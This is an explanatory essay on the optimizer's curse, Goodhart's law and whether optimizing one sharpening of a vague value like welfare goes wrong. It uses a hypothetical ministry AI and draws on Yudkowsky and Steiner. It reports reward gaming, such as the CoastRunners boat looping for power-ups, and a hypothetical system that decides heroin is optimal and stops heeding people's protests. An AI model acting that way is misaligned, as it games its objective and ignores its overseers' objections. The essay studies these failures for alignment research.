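# The optimizer's curse when human values are vague

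## The optimizer's curse and what it means for a value to be vague

The optimizer's curse is a result in decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than its estimate, even when each estimate is unbiased. The result concerns errors of estimation, so it assumes that each option has a true value. Welfare, fairness and many other things that people want more of may have no such exact value, because they are vague. Several exact definitions fit everything that is clear about them, and no further fact makes one definition the correct one.

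Suppose a health ministry hands its budget to a powerful AI system and tells it to maximize welfare. The ministry's engineers write a formula in which each year of life that a plan adds counts for one point, and each year of moderate pain that it adds subtracts 0.2 points. They could just as well have chosen 0.4. Pain clearly makes a life worse, but the concept of welfare isn't precise enough to settle which of the two numbers is right. The system then searches millions of plans and returns the one that scores highest at 0.2. That plan may be nearly as good at 0.4, or its high score may come from adding a great many years of life in pain, which count for less at 0.4. Researchers disagree about which to expect, and part of their disagreement is over whether the optimizer's curse applies to such a case.

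### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Smith and Winkler, two decision analysts at Duke University, named the curse in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reprints their worked examples and adds a short proof.

A decision maker faces n options. Option i has a true value μᵢ, which is what an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. A real analysis has a budget, say $50,000 when the full calculation might cost millions, so it yields only an estimate Vᵢ. The estimate is unbiased if E[Vᵢ | μ] = μᵢ, meaning that it is right on average whatever the true values are. If the estimates are unbiased, someone who chose an option without looking at them would on average get exactly the estimated value.

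The decision maker chooses the option with the highest estimate, i\*. An option's estimate can be the highest because the option is good or because the estimate is too high, and usually both contribute. Upward errors are therefore more common among chosen options than among options in general. The average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value, E[V of i\* − μ of i\*], is the expected disappointment.

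The proof takes one line. Let j be the option that is truly best. Then

V(i\*) − μ(i\*) ≥ V(i\*) − μ(j) ≥ V(j) − μ(j).

The left inequality holds because no true value exceeds μ(j), and the right one because no estimate exceeds V(i\*). The last term averages zero, since j is chosen for its true value and its estimate is unbiased. The first term therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero whenever there is some chance that errors lift another option's estimate above j's. The argument assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution.

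Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate is then the largest of three draws from a standard normal distribution, so on average the decision maker expects 0.85 and gets zero. The expected disappointment is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) extends the series to fifteen options, where it reaches 1.74. Under these assumptions, the disappointment keeps growing as options are added, though more and more slowly, which is one reason the result interests people who think about very powerful search.

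Equal true values are in a sense the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not tell the options apart. If the true values are −Δ, 0 and Δ instead, the disappointment falls as Δ grows. The figures first published for this case were too small because of a simulation error. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts the disappointment at 0.54 for Δ = 1, 0.21 for Δ = 2 and 0.07 for Δ = 3. At Δ = 1, the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time but still overestimates the value of the chosen option by about half a standard deviation.

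Errors that the options share do less harm. For example, rival plans for developing an oil field may all rest on one estimate of how much oil the field holds. If that estimate is too high, it inflates the estimated value of every plan without favouring any of them. In the extreme case where two options are equally good and their errors are always equal, the expected disappointment is zero.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö looked for the effect in 5,610 highway contracts that California's Department of Transportation awarded between 2000 and 2014, mostly to the lowest bidder. These contracts were selected for low cost rather than high value, so the winning bids tend to be too low. The winning bids totaled $24.88 billion and the final payments $27.65 billion. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö attribute about 67 percent of the $2.77 billion difference to selection and 24 percent to a general tendency to underestimate.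 The margins are wide (49 to 82 percent and 0 to 45 percent), and the split depends on a statistical model because nobody learns what the losing bidders' work would have cost.

Even when the forecast was over-optimistic, the choice may still be the best one available, as a statistician who reached a similar result independently in 2007 stresses in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse*. In the example with three worthless options, no choice could have done better.

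When some estimates are much noisier than others, the optimizer's curse can also lead to choosing a worse action. In *Goodhart's Curse*, an essay on the problem of giving AI systems the right goals, Yudkowsky imagines five actions worth $10 each, with errors of about $2, and five more that each lose $20, with errors of about $100. The highest of the ten estimates will belong to one of the losing actions roughly nine times in ten. The noisier estimates are more likely to include a large overestimate, so picking the action with the highest estimate usually loses $20 instead of gaining $10.

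Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian: before ranking the options, pull each estimate toward what one would have expected without it. Suppose that options of this kind have true values spread normally around a prior mean m with variance σ², and that the estimation error has variance τ². Given an unbiased estimate Vᵢ, the best guess at the true value is then

m · τ²/(σ² + τ²) + Vᵢ · σ²/(σ² + τ²).

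This is a weighted average that gives the prior mean more weight when the estimate is noisier. With σ² = τ² and m = 0, an estimate of 2 shrinks to 1. If the decision maker knows that all the options are worth the same, σ² is zero and every estimate shrinks to m, which is correct in the three-option example. Someone who ranks options by these revised figures has an expected disappointment of exactly zero, because each figure is already an average over every state of affairs compatible with the estimates, so picking the largest adds no further error.

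If all the options share the same prior and error variance, the correction lowers expectations without changing the ranking. It can reverse the ranking when the variances differ, because an estimate of $90 with an error of $100, for example, shrinks far more than an estimate of $12 with an error of $2.

The method is only as good as its prior, and Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. Yudkowsky adds that if the prior or the error estimates contain a large flaw, a search over a wide enough space of options will tend to find and exploit it. The ministry has a problem even before it chooses a prior. The correction combines a noisy estimate with prior beliefs about a true value, and if welfare has no true weight for pain, it is unclear what those beliefs would be about.

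### Goodhart's law and Goodhart's curse

Discussions of AI usually call this problem Goodhart's law. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The most commonly quoted version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Yudkowsky gives the example of IBM, which once paid programmers by the line of code. Lines of code were never a very good guide to productivity, and they became a worse one when programmers could earn money by adding lines.

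Yudkowsky calls the combination of Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse "Goodhart's curse". Let V be what people truly value, and let U be the measure that an AI system maximizes instead. U may be a fair guide to V for most options and overestimate it as often as it underestimates it, but the option with the highest U is still likely to be one where U overestimates V. A more powerful system considers more options, so it has more chances to choose one where U is far too high, and small mistakes in defining U come to matter a great deal.

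Yudkowsky argues that if the system treats U as an estimate and keeps improving it, U gets closer to a third term, T, but the gap between T and V remains. T is the formal target, meaning whatever the programmers' rule for learning values would yield if the system had all the relevant facts. In the essay's example, programmers define human values by reference to human brains. The system at first has little information about brains, so it treats people's protests as serious evidence. Later it scans a brain, finds that feeding people heroin is optimal under the given definition, and stops treating protests as evidence.

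Yudkowsky concedes that nobody has yet convincingly stated the exact conditions under which the optimizer's curse occurs. He mentions a case in which a proxy correlated with the true value remains the best guide to it even among the highest-scoring options. The extent of the curse depends heavily on that correlation, and a formula for it comes later.

Goodhart's law and Goodhart's curse both compare a measure with something determinate that it is meant to track. More recent work does the same. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), for example, treats the objective that developers specify as a proxy for their "true intent", and warns of serious failures when strong optimization makes the two diverge. The highway contracts are the simplest case, since the final payment shows how far off the bid was. The ministry will never get a comparable figure to check its welfare formula against. Neither the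 formula with 0.2 nor the one with 0.4 is the true welfare that the other approximates.

### Vague values and their sharpenings

A term is vague when it has borderline cases. In *Vague Value*, Dougherty (2013) starts from a choice between saving a friend and saving strangers. You may save your friend instead of a few strangers but not instead of very many, and no exact number seems to mark the limit. Dougherty considers saving the friend rather than thirteen strangers a borderline case of a permissible act.

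Trade-offs between goods are often unsettled in the same way. One millisecond of pleasure is plainly too little to make up for a broken little toe. Even if some larger amount would be enough, there seems to be no particular millisecond at which it becomes enough. The ministry's price for a year of pain is unsettled in this way too.

Constantinescu points out in *Moral Vagueness* that moral qualities come in degrees, but the degrees have no units. This matters for anyone who has to write a formula, because an optimizer needs numbers for those degrees. Even if honesty depended only on how many lies a person has told, you could count two people's lies exactly and still not know *how much* more honest one of them is than the other. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates calculates that the just man and the unjust man differ in pleasure by 729, which Constantinescu suspects is a joke.

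Someone has to supply them, which means drawing lines where the concept has none. A sharpening (philosophers usually say "precisification") is an exact version of a vague value, written as a function that scores every option. It is admissible if it respects all the clear cases of the vague value. In the rescue case, a rule that allows you to save your friend instead of up to twelve strangers is admissible, and so is one that sets the limit at fourteen, but not one that sets it at a million. For the ministry, 0.2 and 0.4 are both admissible weights for a year of moderate pain, while a negative weight, which would count the pain as a benefit, is not. The boundary of the admissible sharpenings may also be vague, since it is hard to say when a weight becomes too high to count as a reading of "welfare". Dougherty notes that philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

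Admissible sharpenings, the acceptable ways of making a vague value precise, largely agree on everyday cases, which we can call the familiar range. Most plans that a ministry would ordinarily consider add little pain, so they score about the same under either weighting of pain. But the highest-scoring of millions of plans need not be like them.

Vagueness is easy to confuse with ignorance. The ministry may not know how many lives a new vaccine would save, but it could find out by running a trial, whereas no trial could establish whether a year of moderate pain should count as a loss of 0.2 or 0.4. Some philosophers reject this contrast. On the view that Dougherty calls an epistemic explanation, an exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, and baldness looks vague only because we don't know the number. Many people find it incredible that our loose use of words could fix such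 an exact line. The view is easier to accept where the line might exist in nature, as it perhaps does between orangutans and other animals. Someone who believes that value is equally part of the structure of the world can say the same about welfare. If that is right, there is one true figure for the loss from pain, and the ministry's 0.2 is a guess at it. The optimizer's curse then applies in its ordinary form, so long as the resulting scores are unbiased. The harder question arises if there is no further fact about which figure is correct, and this is what "vague" means from here on.

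Disagreement is also distinct from vagueness, though the two often occur together. A borderline case has strong reasons on both sides. Constantinescu observes that one person weighing them will feel torn, while two people may argue. Derek Parfit, whom he quotes, thought that some moral disputes persist because each side wrongly assumes that the act must either be wrong or not be wrong. But people also disagree about questions that have definite answers, and an official deciding alone can still face a question that has none. If the whole ministry voted for 0.2, the disagreement would end, but the meaning of "welfare" would be as vague as before.

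Some values may be incommensurable. Perhaps neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative either. Dougherty argues that incommensurability is different from vagueness. It may be vague at what stage of development it becomes wrong to destroy an embryo, but that case does not seem to involve two incommensurable values. John Broome thinks the supposed examples of incommensurability are actually cases of vagueness. The question about optimization arises on either view, whenever several scoring functions are equally acceptable and a system maximizes one of them. How an agent ought to act when its values are indeterminate is a separate question.

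### Gap, regret and poor outcomes

Suppose the ministry's system has maximized welfare at a price of 0.2. The question "Does the plan do badly at 0.4?" can mean three things, and the answer can depend on which is meant.

The gap is the plan's score under the sharpening that the system optimized, minus its score under the other sharpening, on a common scale. It is the closest analogue of expected disappointment, with the other sharpening in place of the true value. Regret is the best score available under the other sharpening, minus the chosen plan's score under that sharpening. (Ben-Haim uses "regret" differently, for the ordinary shortfall of value below estimate.) An outcome is poor if its score under the other sharpening is below a stated baseline, such as the score for leaving the budget as it is.

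The table uses invented figures to show how the three differ. In each row, the system can fund the programme named, fund a painless rival, or change nothing, which scores zero. All figures are in thousands of years or points.

| Programme chosen at 0.2 | Years of life added | Years of pain added | Score at 0.2 | Score at 0.4 | Rival's score at either price | Gap | Regret at 0.4 | Poor at 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
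| Surgery | 100 | 50 | 90 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 0 | No |
| Life support | 100 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 75 | 20 | 15 | No |
| Harsh drug | 30 | 100 | 10 | −10 | 5 | 20 | 15 | Yes |

Surgery has a gap of 10 but no regret, since it is the best plan at either price. Life support and the harsh drug have the same gap and regret as each other, but at 0.4 life support is a large improvement on the present budget, while the harsh drug leaves people worse off than if the ministry had done nothing. Similarly, in the earlier example of the original curse with three worthless options, the expected disappointment was 0.85 even though no other choice would have been better.

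The three measures also require different information. Measuring the gap requires a common scale, which the ministry has only because both of its formulas count years of healthy life. Two sharpenings of fairness might share no unit, and the size of the gap would then depend on how their scales were aligned. Measuring regret requires only the scale of a single sharpening, and judging an outcome poor requires only ranking it against the baseline. The following sections treat the three separately because a large gap does not by itself show that regret is large, and neither by itself shows that the outcome is poor.

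## The view that optimizing one sharpening drives it away from the others

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes the pattern behind this view in his 2018 essay "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life". Two qualities that go together in ordinary cases often diverge at the extremes. People with a strong grip tend to have strong arms, for example, but the person with the strongest grip probably doesn't have the strongest arms. Alexander thinks the same is true of moral systems. A utilitarian, who wants to maximize happiness, and a devout believer, who wants to do God's will, agree that people should give to charity and not rob the poor. But with unlimited power, each might build a world that the other would hardly recognize as good.

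Alexander compares this to the train map of the San Francisco Bay Area, on which several lines share a stretch of track and then branch off to opposite ends of the region. A passenger who stays on the shared stretch can take any line without knowing which one it is. Likewise, people can make everyday moral judgments without settling exactly which rule they are following. He finds that his own intuitions follow all the rules at once, so they give him no direction where the rules diverge.

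The admissible sharpenings of a vague value agree about familiar outcomes. An AI system that searches for the highest score under one of them may well arrive at an unfamiliar outcome, and on this view the other sharpenings will often score that outcome badly.

### Why people may have no true value function

Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five posts about AI systems that learn human values by observing people, uses this pattern to make an argument about Goodhart's law. In the usual account, maximizing a proxy U drives it away from V, what people truly want. For example, if schools teach only the 100 questions on a test, scores go up and education gets worse. Steiner objects that this account assumes a V that people don't have.

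He argues that humans are physical systems, and that nothing in a physical system is labelled as its values. To work out a person's values, an observer has to decide what situation the person is in, which physical system counts as the person, how to infer wants from behaviour, what to do about inconsistencies, and how to extend the result to new situations. Different decisions lead to different values. For example, two observers may agree about everything a reluctant addict says and does, but one may say that he wants heroin and the other that he doesn't want it and can't help taking it.

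People also switch between models of themselves without noticing. Someone who says "I like dancing" is thinking of activities that fill part of a day, while someone who says "I like tasting sugar" is thinking of sensations that last a moment. Steiner compares values to the ideal gas law, which is useful within a limited range but is not fundamental physics.

Steiner's models of human values are much like sharpenings. Each gives its own scores, several are acceptable, and no further fact makes one of them correct. But Steiner starts from the difficulty of modelling people, whereas the ministry's problem comes from the vagueness of the word "welfare". His argument therefore covers wants that nobody would ordinarily call vague.

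One reader commented on the first post that the list of decisions shows only that values are hard to infer, not that they don't exist. Steiner replied that he was mostly arguing against a naive picture in which humans have a utility function and we judge an AI system by comparing its results with that function. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because if one way of modelling people is correct and we can't tell which, the ordinary optimizer's curse still applies. The addict example supports Steiner better than the list does, because it is hard to say what discovery would prove either observer wrong.

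Steiner gives much of the credit to Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who had already argued that human preferences are underdefined. In a discussion below the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner also credits him with the ideas that underdefined preferences account for a less obvious part of what people call Goodhart's law, and that we can respond by picking something that seems good to us. Armstrong also describes Goodhart's law as "model splintering" for values, meaning that a model breaks down in situations it didn't originally cover. His slides present a general framework for moving between models, with Aristotle's physics and quantum mechanics among the examples, and list Goodhart problems and underdefined preferences as two of its applications.

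Armstrong and Steiner differ in emphasis. Another participant in the discussion says Armstrong thinks the final product has to be a utility function, because a system that maximizes one is stable when it reflects on its own goals. That would mean choosing a single sharpening and optimizing it. Steiner says he is less interested than Armstrong in building imperfect models of people with existing tools, and more interested in new techniques for learning the entire structure of those models.

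### Absolute and Relative Goodhart

Steiner calls the usual version of Goodhart's law Absolute Goodhart because it compares a proxy with fixed true values. His own version, Relative Goodhart, compares one model with other models, especially those that people find obvious when they reason in words. In this version, making the world extremely good under one interpretation of human values is often bad under others.

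Under Absolute Goodhart, the ministry would have to compare its formula with the population's true welfare, which it can't do even in principle if welfare is vague. Under Relative Goodhart, it would compare a plan's score at 0.2 with its score at 0.4, which takes a few minutes once there is a plan. Steiner considers this the great advantage of the relative version, since everything in a comparison between models is knowable. But he admits that nobody yet has a general way to compare preferences across models.

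The two versions of Goodhart's law coincide on easy problems. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, by rewarding it for its score. The system learned to drive the boat in a circle and collect the same three power-ups repeatedly, crashing and on fire, without ever finishing the race. This was a failure under any reasonable model of what the designers wanted. The designers were wrong about what their system would do. Steiner says that most standard examples of the law are like this, which makes them poor evidence for a claim about vague values.

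He expects real conflicts between models when people have to judge something too large to take in. Nobody can picture a whole galaxy, so people apply simple rules to the parts they understand. Those rules conflict in ways that never come up in tic-tac-toe, where anyone can survey the whole game and say what they want from it.

Relative Goodhart also covers some bad behaviour that Absolute Goodhart has trouble describing. Suppose an AI system repeatedly faces moral dilemmas in which people's intuitions are evenly balanced, and each time it picks whichever answer leads to more paperclips. Steiner thinks this is bad, although it is hard to say what is wrong with any particular answer. The example is a problem for the view that a scoring function is acceptable as long as it respects the clear cases, because the paperclip rule operates only in the unclear ones. One could reply that paperclips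 clearly shouldn't decide moral questions, so the rule was never admissible. But then admissibility depends on the reasons behind a score as well as its verdicts.

### Four ways in which sharpenings come apart

Steiner borrows four mechanisms from a taxonomy of Goodhart's law by Scott Garrabrant, another AI alignment researcher. In each, he judges failure by other reasonable models instead of by the true values. The ministry example can illustrate all four.

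The regressional mechanism is the closest to the optimizer's curse, with disagreement between models in place of noise. A plan's score under one model has a part that the other models share and a part that they don't, and selection favours both. If a plan adds L years of life and P years of pain, the ministry's formulas divide as follows:

score at 0.2 = (L − 0.3P) + 0.1P

score at 0.4 = (L − 0.3P) − 0.1P

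Both scores include the part in brackets. A system that looks for the highest score at 0.2 favours plans with a large 0.1P, and that same amount is subtracted from their score at 0.4.

Suppose that the shared part and the 0.1P part are independent and normally distributed around zero across plans, with standard deviations of 2 and 1, and that P is negative for plans that relieve pain. The plan that scores best of ten at 0.2 then averages 3.44 there, but only 2.06 at 0.4. The average gap is 1.38. The average regret is also 1.38, because choosing by the 0.4 formula would have found a plan that scores 3.44 at 0.4 on average. The average plan scores zero at 0.4, so the chosen plan is still much better than an ordinary one. The regressional mechanism here produces a gap and some regret without making a poor outcome likely.

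A reader of the series raised the related doubt that if every estimate is equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the right one to pick, even though it will turn out worse than estimated. Steiner agreed, but answered that models rarely disagree by the same amount everywhere. Curves fitted to the same data points stay close together near those points and can diverge sharply further away. The disagreement is therefore largest among unfamiliar options, just as the largest errors in Yudkowsky's example belonged to the losing actions.

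Under the extremal mechanism, a world that one model scores extremely high probably looks very different from the everyday world in which people formed the model, and small differences between models can become large there. The two formulas for welfare differ by 0.2P. A plan that adds a thousand years of pain separates them by 200 points, which is negligible at the scale of a national budget. A plan to keep every dying patient alive on machines for decades might add ten million years of pain and separate them by two million points. Steiner regards the regressional and extremal mechanisms as simplified versions of the same mathematics, with the regressional one also assuming that the noise is well behaved.

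Even two million points may not make the plan a poor one. At a weight of 0.4, a year of life in moderate pain still counts for 0.6 of a healthy year, so if all the pain falls in the years that the machines add, the plan beats doing nothing under both formulas. The extremal mechanism can cause a disaster only if the sharpenings disagree about more than a weight. For example, one might count only how pleasant people's experiences are, while another also counts whether they know what is happening around them. The first could then give its highest score to a population in a permanent drugged dream.

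That example raises a difficulty for the whole view. Most people would say that the drugged population is *clearly* badly off. If so, the formula that counts only pleasure gets a clear case wrong and isn't admissible, and the failure is an ordinary mistake about what welfare means. Steiner makes a similar point about images that a classifier scores very highly as "dog" but no human would call a dog. He expects such outcomes to be unambiguously bad, so avoiding them doesn't require thinking about vagueness. The case required for Relative Goodhart is harder to construct, because the outcome has to be extreme and some admissible sharpenings must rate it as bad while at least one other ranks it first.

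In the causal mechanism, a proxy correlates with what people want but doesn't cause it, so someone can raise the proxy without changing anything else. The same thing can happen without true values when what is valued under one model is usually caused by what is valued under another. The ministry could define welfare by how contented people say they are, or by the health and company that normally make them contented. A mild sedative in the water supply would improve welfare under the first definition but not the second.

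Steiner adds a related problem about levels of detail. One model may score whole days and another single moments, so a system might change the moments a great deal without affecting anything in the coarser model. Someone who likes both dancing and sugar, he says, shouldn't give up dancing to stay at home and eat sugar continually.

The adversarial mechanism involves another agent with its own goals. If the makers of a painful life-prolonging drug learn that the ministry uses 0.2, they can design proposals that score well at that figure. The ministry will then buy far more of the drug than it would have at 0.4. The makers can do this without any view about which figure is right.

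### Leaving the domain of validity

Steiner calls the region in which a preference is a reliable guide its "domain of validity". He considers two ways to define it. A model might come with a stated limit, such as a note that Newtonian mechanics fails above a tenth of the speed of light. Alternatively, we could compare many similar models and trust them where they broadly agree. The second definition is close to the familiar range, except that trust falls gradually as disagreement grows.

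On this view, people have preferences about how others should interpret them, which Steiner calls meta-preferences. He considers one of these crucial, a conservative wish to keep the world inside the region where our preferences make sense. Because of it, he gives more weight to pessimistic models than to optimistic ones when the two disagree.

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner rejects the hope that some of the strange worlds outside that region are wonderful in ways we can't yet appreciate. He writes that there is "no indescribable heavenworld" in the states where models of our preferences all start to disagree. He says the whole notion of human preferences breaks down there, and he considers that bad.

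The step from divergence to harm is necessary to the argument but open to question. Suppose that three admissible sharpenings score a strange outcome very low and a fourth scores it very high. Steiner denies that there is any such thing as true value, so he can't call the outcome bad for lacking it and has to rely on the meta-preference against going there. He acknowledges that judging systems by our preferences about how they should model us is self-referential, but finds this acceptable. He also says that meta-preferences are limited in scope and can conflict. People who would welcome a radically different future have meta-preferences too, and he gives them little reason to change their minds.

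A commenter on the last post observed that sometimes every option lies outside the familiar range, because the future will differ from the past, especially if AI systems invent new technologies. Steiner was mainly concerned with situations that someone has picked because they make our judgments go badly wrong, and the commenter agreed that those are dangerous. Steiner grants elsewhere in the post that avoiding unfamiliar territory altogether can be a serious drawback for anyone with large ambitions.

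Steiner has since stood by the argument, writing "I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence" in a comment on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The essay explores the worry that, if optimizing anything but your own exact values ends in disaster, you should fear other people's power about as much as a paperclip-maximizing machine's. Another commenter agreed with Steiner and proposed treating the study of human values as a soft science, in which careful practitioners don't trust a model beyond the range where experiments support it.

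### Is the problem worse without a true value?

The reader who thought that values might merely be hard to infer had a second objection, which would make Steiner's conclusion bleaker. He regards Goodhart's law as an impossibility result. Such a result is stronger when it holds even under helpful assumptions, and in his opinion the existence of a true value V is one of those assumptions. Goodhart's law shows that aiming at a proxy is dangerous even when a right answer exists. If there is no right answer, he argues, the danger can only grow, or at least change its form.

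The reasoning is valid if V makes the task easier without changing it. But V also defines success, since a plan succeeds if it is good according to V. If there is no true value, somebody has to say what success means, and there are several possibilities.

A strict standard would require a plan to be good under every admissible sharpening. The plans that pass can't outnumber those that any single sharpening approves, and there may be none. By this standard the reader is right, and losing the true value shrinks the target or leaves it unchanged. A lenient standard would accept a plan that is good under at least one admissible sharpening. The target is then at least as large as before, and a system that maximizes any admissible sharpening hits it, provided that good plans exist.

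The harsh drug from the earlier table is better than the present budget when the weight on pain is 0.2 and worse when it is 0.4, so it fails the strict standard and passes the lenient one. If there were a true weight for pain, it would determine whether the drug was an improvement.

*Goodhart: Endgame* takes a position between two standards for an AI system. The strict standard requires the system to hit the "vanishingly small target" of our true values, while the lenient one lets it land anywhere in a "fuzzy blob" of values that an observer could reasonably attribute to us. Steiner doesn't regard Goodhart's law as a fatal obstacle, because the system only has to land somewhere in the blob. But he can't accept the fully lenient standard, because a system could meet it by maximizing one reasonable model and ignoring the rest, which is the behaviour that Relative Goodhart warns about. He relies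 on meta-preferences to determine where between the two standards to settle, and he lists learning those preferences as an unsolved problem.

Much of the danger in Absolute Goodhart comes from nobody being able to look up the true value, V. When there is no true value, the ministry can instead look up a plan's score at 0.4 and reject the plan if the score is too low. This makes the task easier in one respect, at least while the ministry can list the sharpenings that matter.

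Even when there is a true value, Goodhart's law probably doesn't show that optimizing a proxy must fail. Game-playing systems are a simple counterexample. Steiner describes one that learned to play Breakout, a game in which the player knocks out bricks with a ball, by maximizing its score. The score isn't a perfect measure of what people want, because bricks at the back earn more points and the system goes for them first even if a human would rather finish the round quickly. The system still plays very well, because the game offers no way to get a high score by playing badly. Steiner doesn't expect this to hold for powerful systems in the real world, where there is much more room for perverse solutions.

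Mathematical work also finds that the result is conditional. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* studies a model in which the proxy U is the true value V plus an independent error X. It proves that Goodhart's law takes hold if extremely large errors are common enough compared with extremely large true values, but not if such errors are sufficiently rare. A reviewer finds the independence assumption implausible, because proxies usually fail when they behave differently in a new domain. *Take Goodhart Seriously* claims that errors in training always make a model deviate from the intended objective, however well the developers specify it. But the deviation may be small, and it needn't make the outcome poor.

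The mathematics only requires V to be a fixed function, which doesn't have to be the truth about welfare. The ministry can therefore use its formula with 0.4 as V and the one with 0.2 as the proxy. The "error" is then 0.2P, which isn't independent of V because years of pain also count in the formula with 0.4, so the theorem about large errors doesn't apply as it stands. Whether the two scores diverge or stay close still depends on how much life and how much pain the top-scoring plans add. This would be just as true if one of the formulas were the truth about welfare.

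## The view that without a true value there is nothing to overestimate

To overestimate a plan is to think it worth more than it is. If nothing fixes exactly what the plan is worth, it is hard to see how the ministry's system could have overestimated it. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The optimizer's curse is an error about a true value. The chosen option's estimate is higher than what the option is really worth.
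2. If a value is vague, no truth settles which admissible sharpening gives an option's real worth.
3. A system that picks the best option under an admissible sharpening has scored that option correctly by a standard that respects every clear case.
4. So the system has made no error, and the curse does not apply to its choice.

The argument is strongest when the system makes no factual mistakes. Suppose it knows exactly how many years of life and how much pain each plan adds, and it chooses life support, which scores 80,000 points at a weight of 0.2 for pain. Smith and Winkler define true value as the result of an unlimited analysis, which would also give 80,000 here. Someone who objects that life support is worth only 60,000 has used a weight of 0.4 and has not found a mistake in the calculation.

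A broader version of this view concerns alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. If nothing determines what people want, the argument goes, nothing determines whether an AI system is misaligned, so there is no alignment problem. Much alignment research assumes that something does determine what people want. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a review of alignment papers, found that 79 percent neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", while 90 percent treated values as measurable.

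Whether either version succeeds depends largely on what vagueness is.

### If an exact weight exists but nobody can know it

Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of epistemicism, the view that vague words have hidden exact boundaries. He thinks a word's boundary depends on how the whole community uses it, and would have been elsewhere if people had used the word slightly differently. *Indeterminate Oughts* (J. Robert G. Williams, 2017) illustrates this with a long series of colour patches. Someone who says that patch 545 is the last blue one may be right, but they could so easily have been wrong that they don't know it.

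On this view, there is a true value even when human values are vague, so the premise is false and the ordinary curse applies. Suppose that the true weight for pain is 0.3 and that the ministry's guess is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4. The guess is right on average, and so is the score of every plan. The system must choose between the harsh drug, which adds 30,000 years of life and 100,000 years of pain, and a painless rival worth 5,000 points. If the guess is 0.2, the drug scores 10,000 and the system picks it, but its true value is 0. If the guess is 0.4, the drug scores −10,000, so the system picks the rival and gets the 5,000 points it expected. The average disappointment is 5,000 points, because the system picks the drug only when it overestimates the drug's value.

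The Bayesian correction also applies. It requires the ministry to have prior beliefs about the true weight and, according to epistemicism, there is one. If the ministry considers 0.2 and 0.4 equally probable, the expected score of each plan is its score at 0.3. The ministry would then choose the painless rivals over the harsh drug and life support, but still choose surgery.

Williams distinguishes uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about what matters, and would ignore the second kind when working out what someone ought to do. Suppose you think an outcome is equally likely to be worth one or zero, and you could instead have something worth 0.8. If your uncertainty is factual, the outcome has an expected value of 0.5 and you should take the alternative. If your uncertainty is about values, Williams thinks you ought to go by the outcome's true value, even though you can't tell what it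 is. He is inclined to treat uncertainty due to vagueness as factual, but knows of no compelling argument either way. If such uncertainty is not factual, averaging the ministry's two weights is the wrong correction.

Williams also doubts that Williamson's theory works for moral words. In a thought experiment by Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons, people on a distant planet use "permissible" for acts that conform to Kant's categorical imperative, while people on Earth use it for acts with good consequences. Visitors would conclude that the two societies disagree about what is permissible, not that they mean different things by the word. If the visitors are right, even a large change in usage does not change the meaning of "permissible", whereas Williamson's theory requires that small changes in usage do. The objection is weaker if "welfare" is a technical term in health economics, which could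 easily have acquired a slightly different meaning, and stronger if it is the ministry's word for whatever it ought to promote.

Williams prefers a different theory for those who want to treat vagueness as ordinary uncertainty. It takes indeterminacy to be a basic feature of the world, which people can be uncertain about just as they are about whether floods will stop the trains tomorrow. But value trade-offs don't always behave like ordinary uncertainty. In an example Williams borrows from the philosopher Miriam Schoenfield, someone is torn between giving to an arts charity and a homeless charity. On Ruth Chang's account of such hard choices, either gift is permissible. If the donor were only uncertain which did more good, both gifts would be permissible only if their expected values were exactly equal. An extra penny for either charity would then settle the matter, but in fact it makes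 no difference.

### If no sharpening is the correct one

Supervaluationism evaluates a vague sentence under every admissible sharpening. A sentence is supertrue if it is true under all of them, superfalse if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither (Iacona and Iaquinto 2025, *Quantitative supervaluationism*). The traditional theory identifies truth with supertruth. "Life support is worth less than its score of 80,000" is false at 0.2 and true at 0.4, so on this theory it is neither true nor false.

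This isn't enough to support the no-error argument, whose conclusion is that the system *hasn't* overestimated life support. That conclusion is also true at one weight and false at the other, so supervaluationists can accept that "the system has overestimated life support" isn't true without accepting that "the system hasn't overestimated life support" is true.

Some claims about error are even supertrue. Under either weight, the formula that uses the other weight misstates the value of life support by 20,000 points. So "at least one of the two formulas is wrong about life support" is true under both sharpenings, although neither formula is determinately wrong. Iacona and Iaquinto give a similar example of a man drifting off to sleep. At some point it may be unsettled whether he is awake or asleep, yet true that he is one or the other.

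Williams prefers a version in which one sharpening is correct, but it is indeterminate which. The accusation is then either true or false, but nothing determines which. A view that Iacona and Iaquinto call nihilism fits the no-error argument better. It denies that any sharpening is correct, so a vague sentence can be true only relative to a sharpening. The system is then neither simply wrong nor simply right about life support, since its score is correct relative to 0.2 and incorrect relative to 0.4.

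Iacona and Iaquinto also define a sentence's degree of truth as the total weight of the sharpenings under which it is true. Suppose there are eleven admissible figures for pain, from 0.20 to 0.40 in steps of 0.02, all with equal weight. "Life support is worth less than 80,000" is true under ten of them, so its degree of truth is 0.91. "The harsh drug is better than the present budget" is true under five, so its degree of truth is 0.45. A claim that a value was overestimated can therefore be nearly true without being supertrue, although its degree of truth depends on the weights, and it may be vague what those should be.

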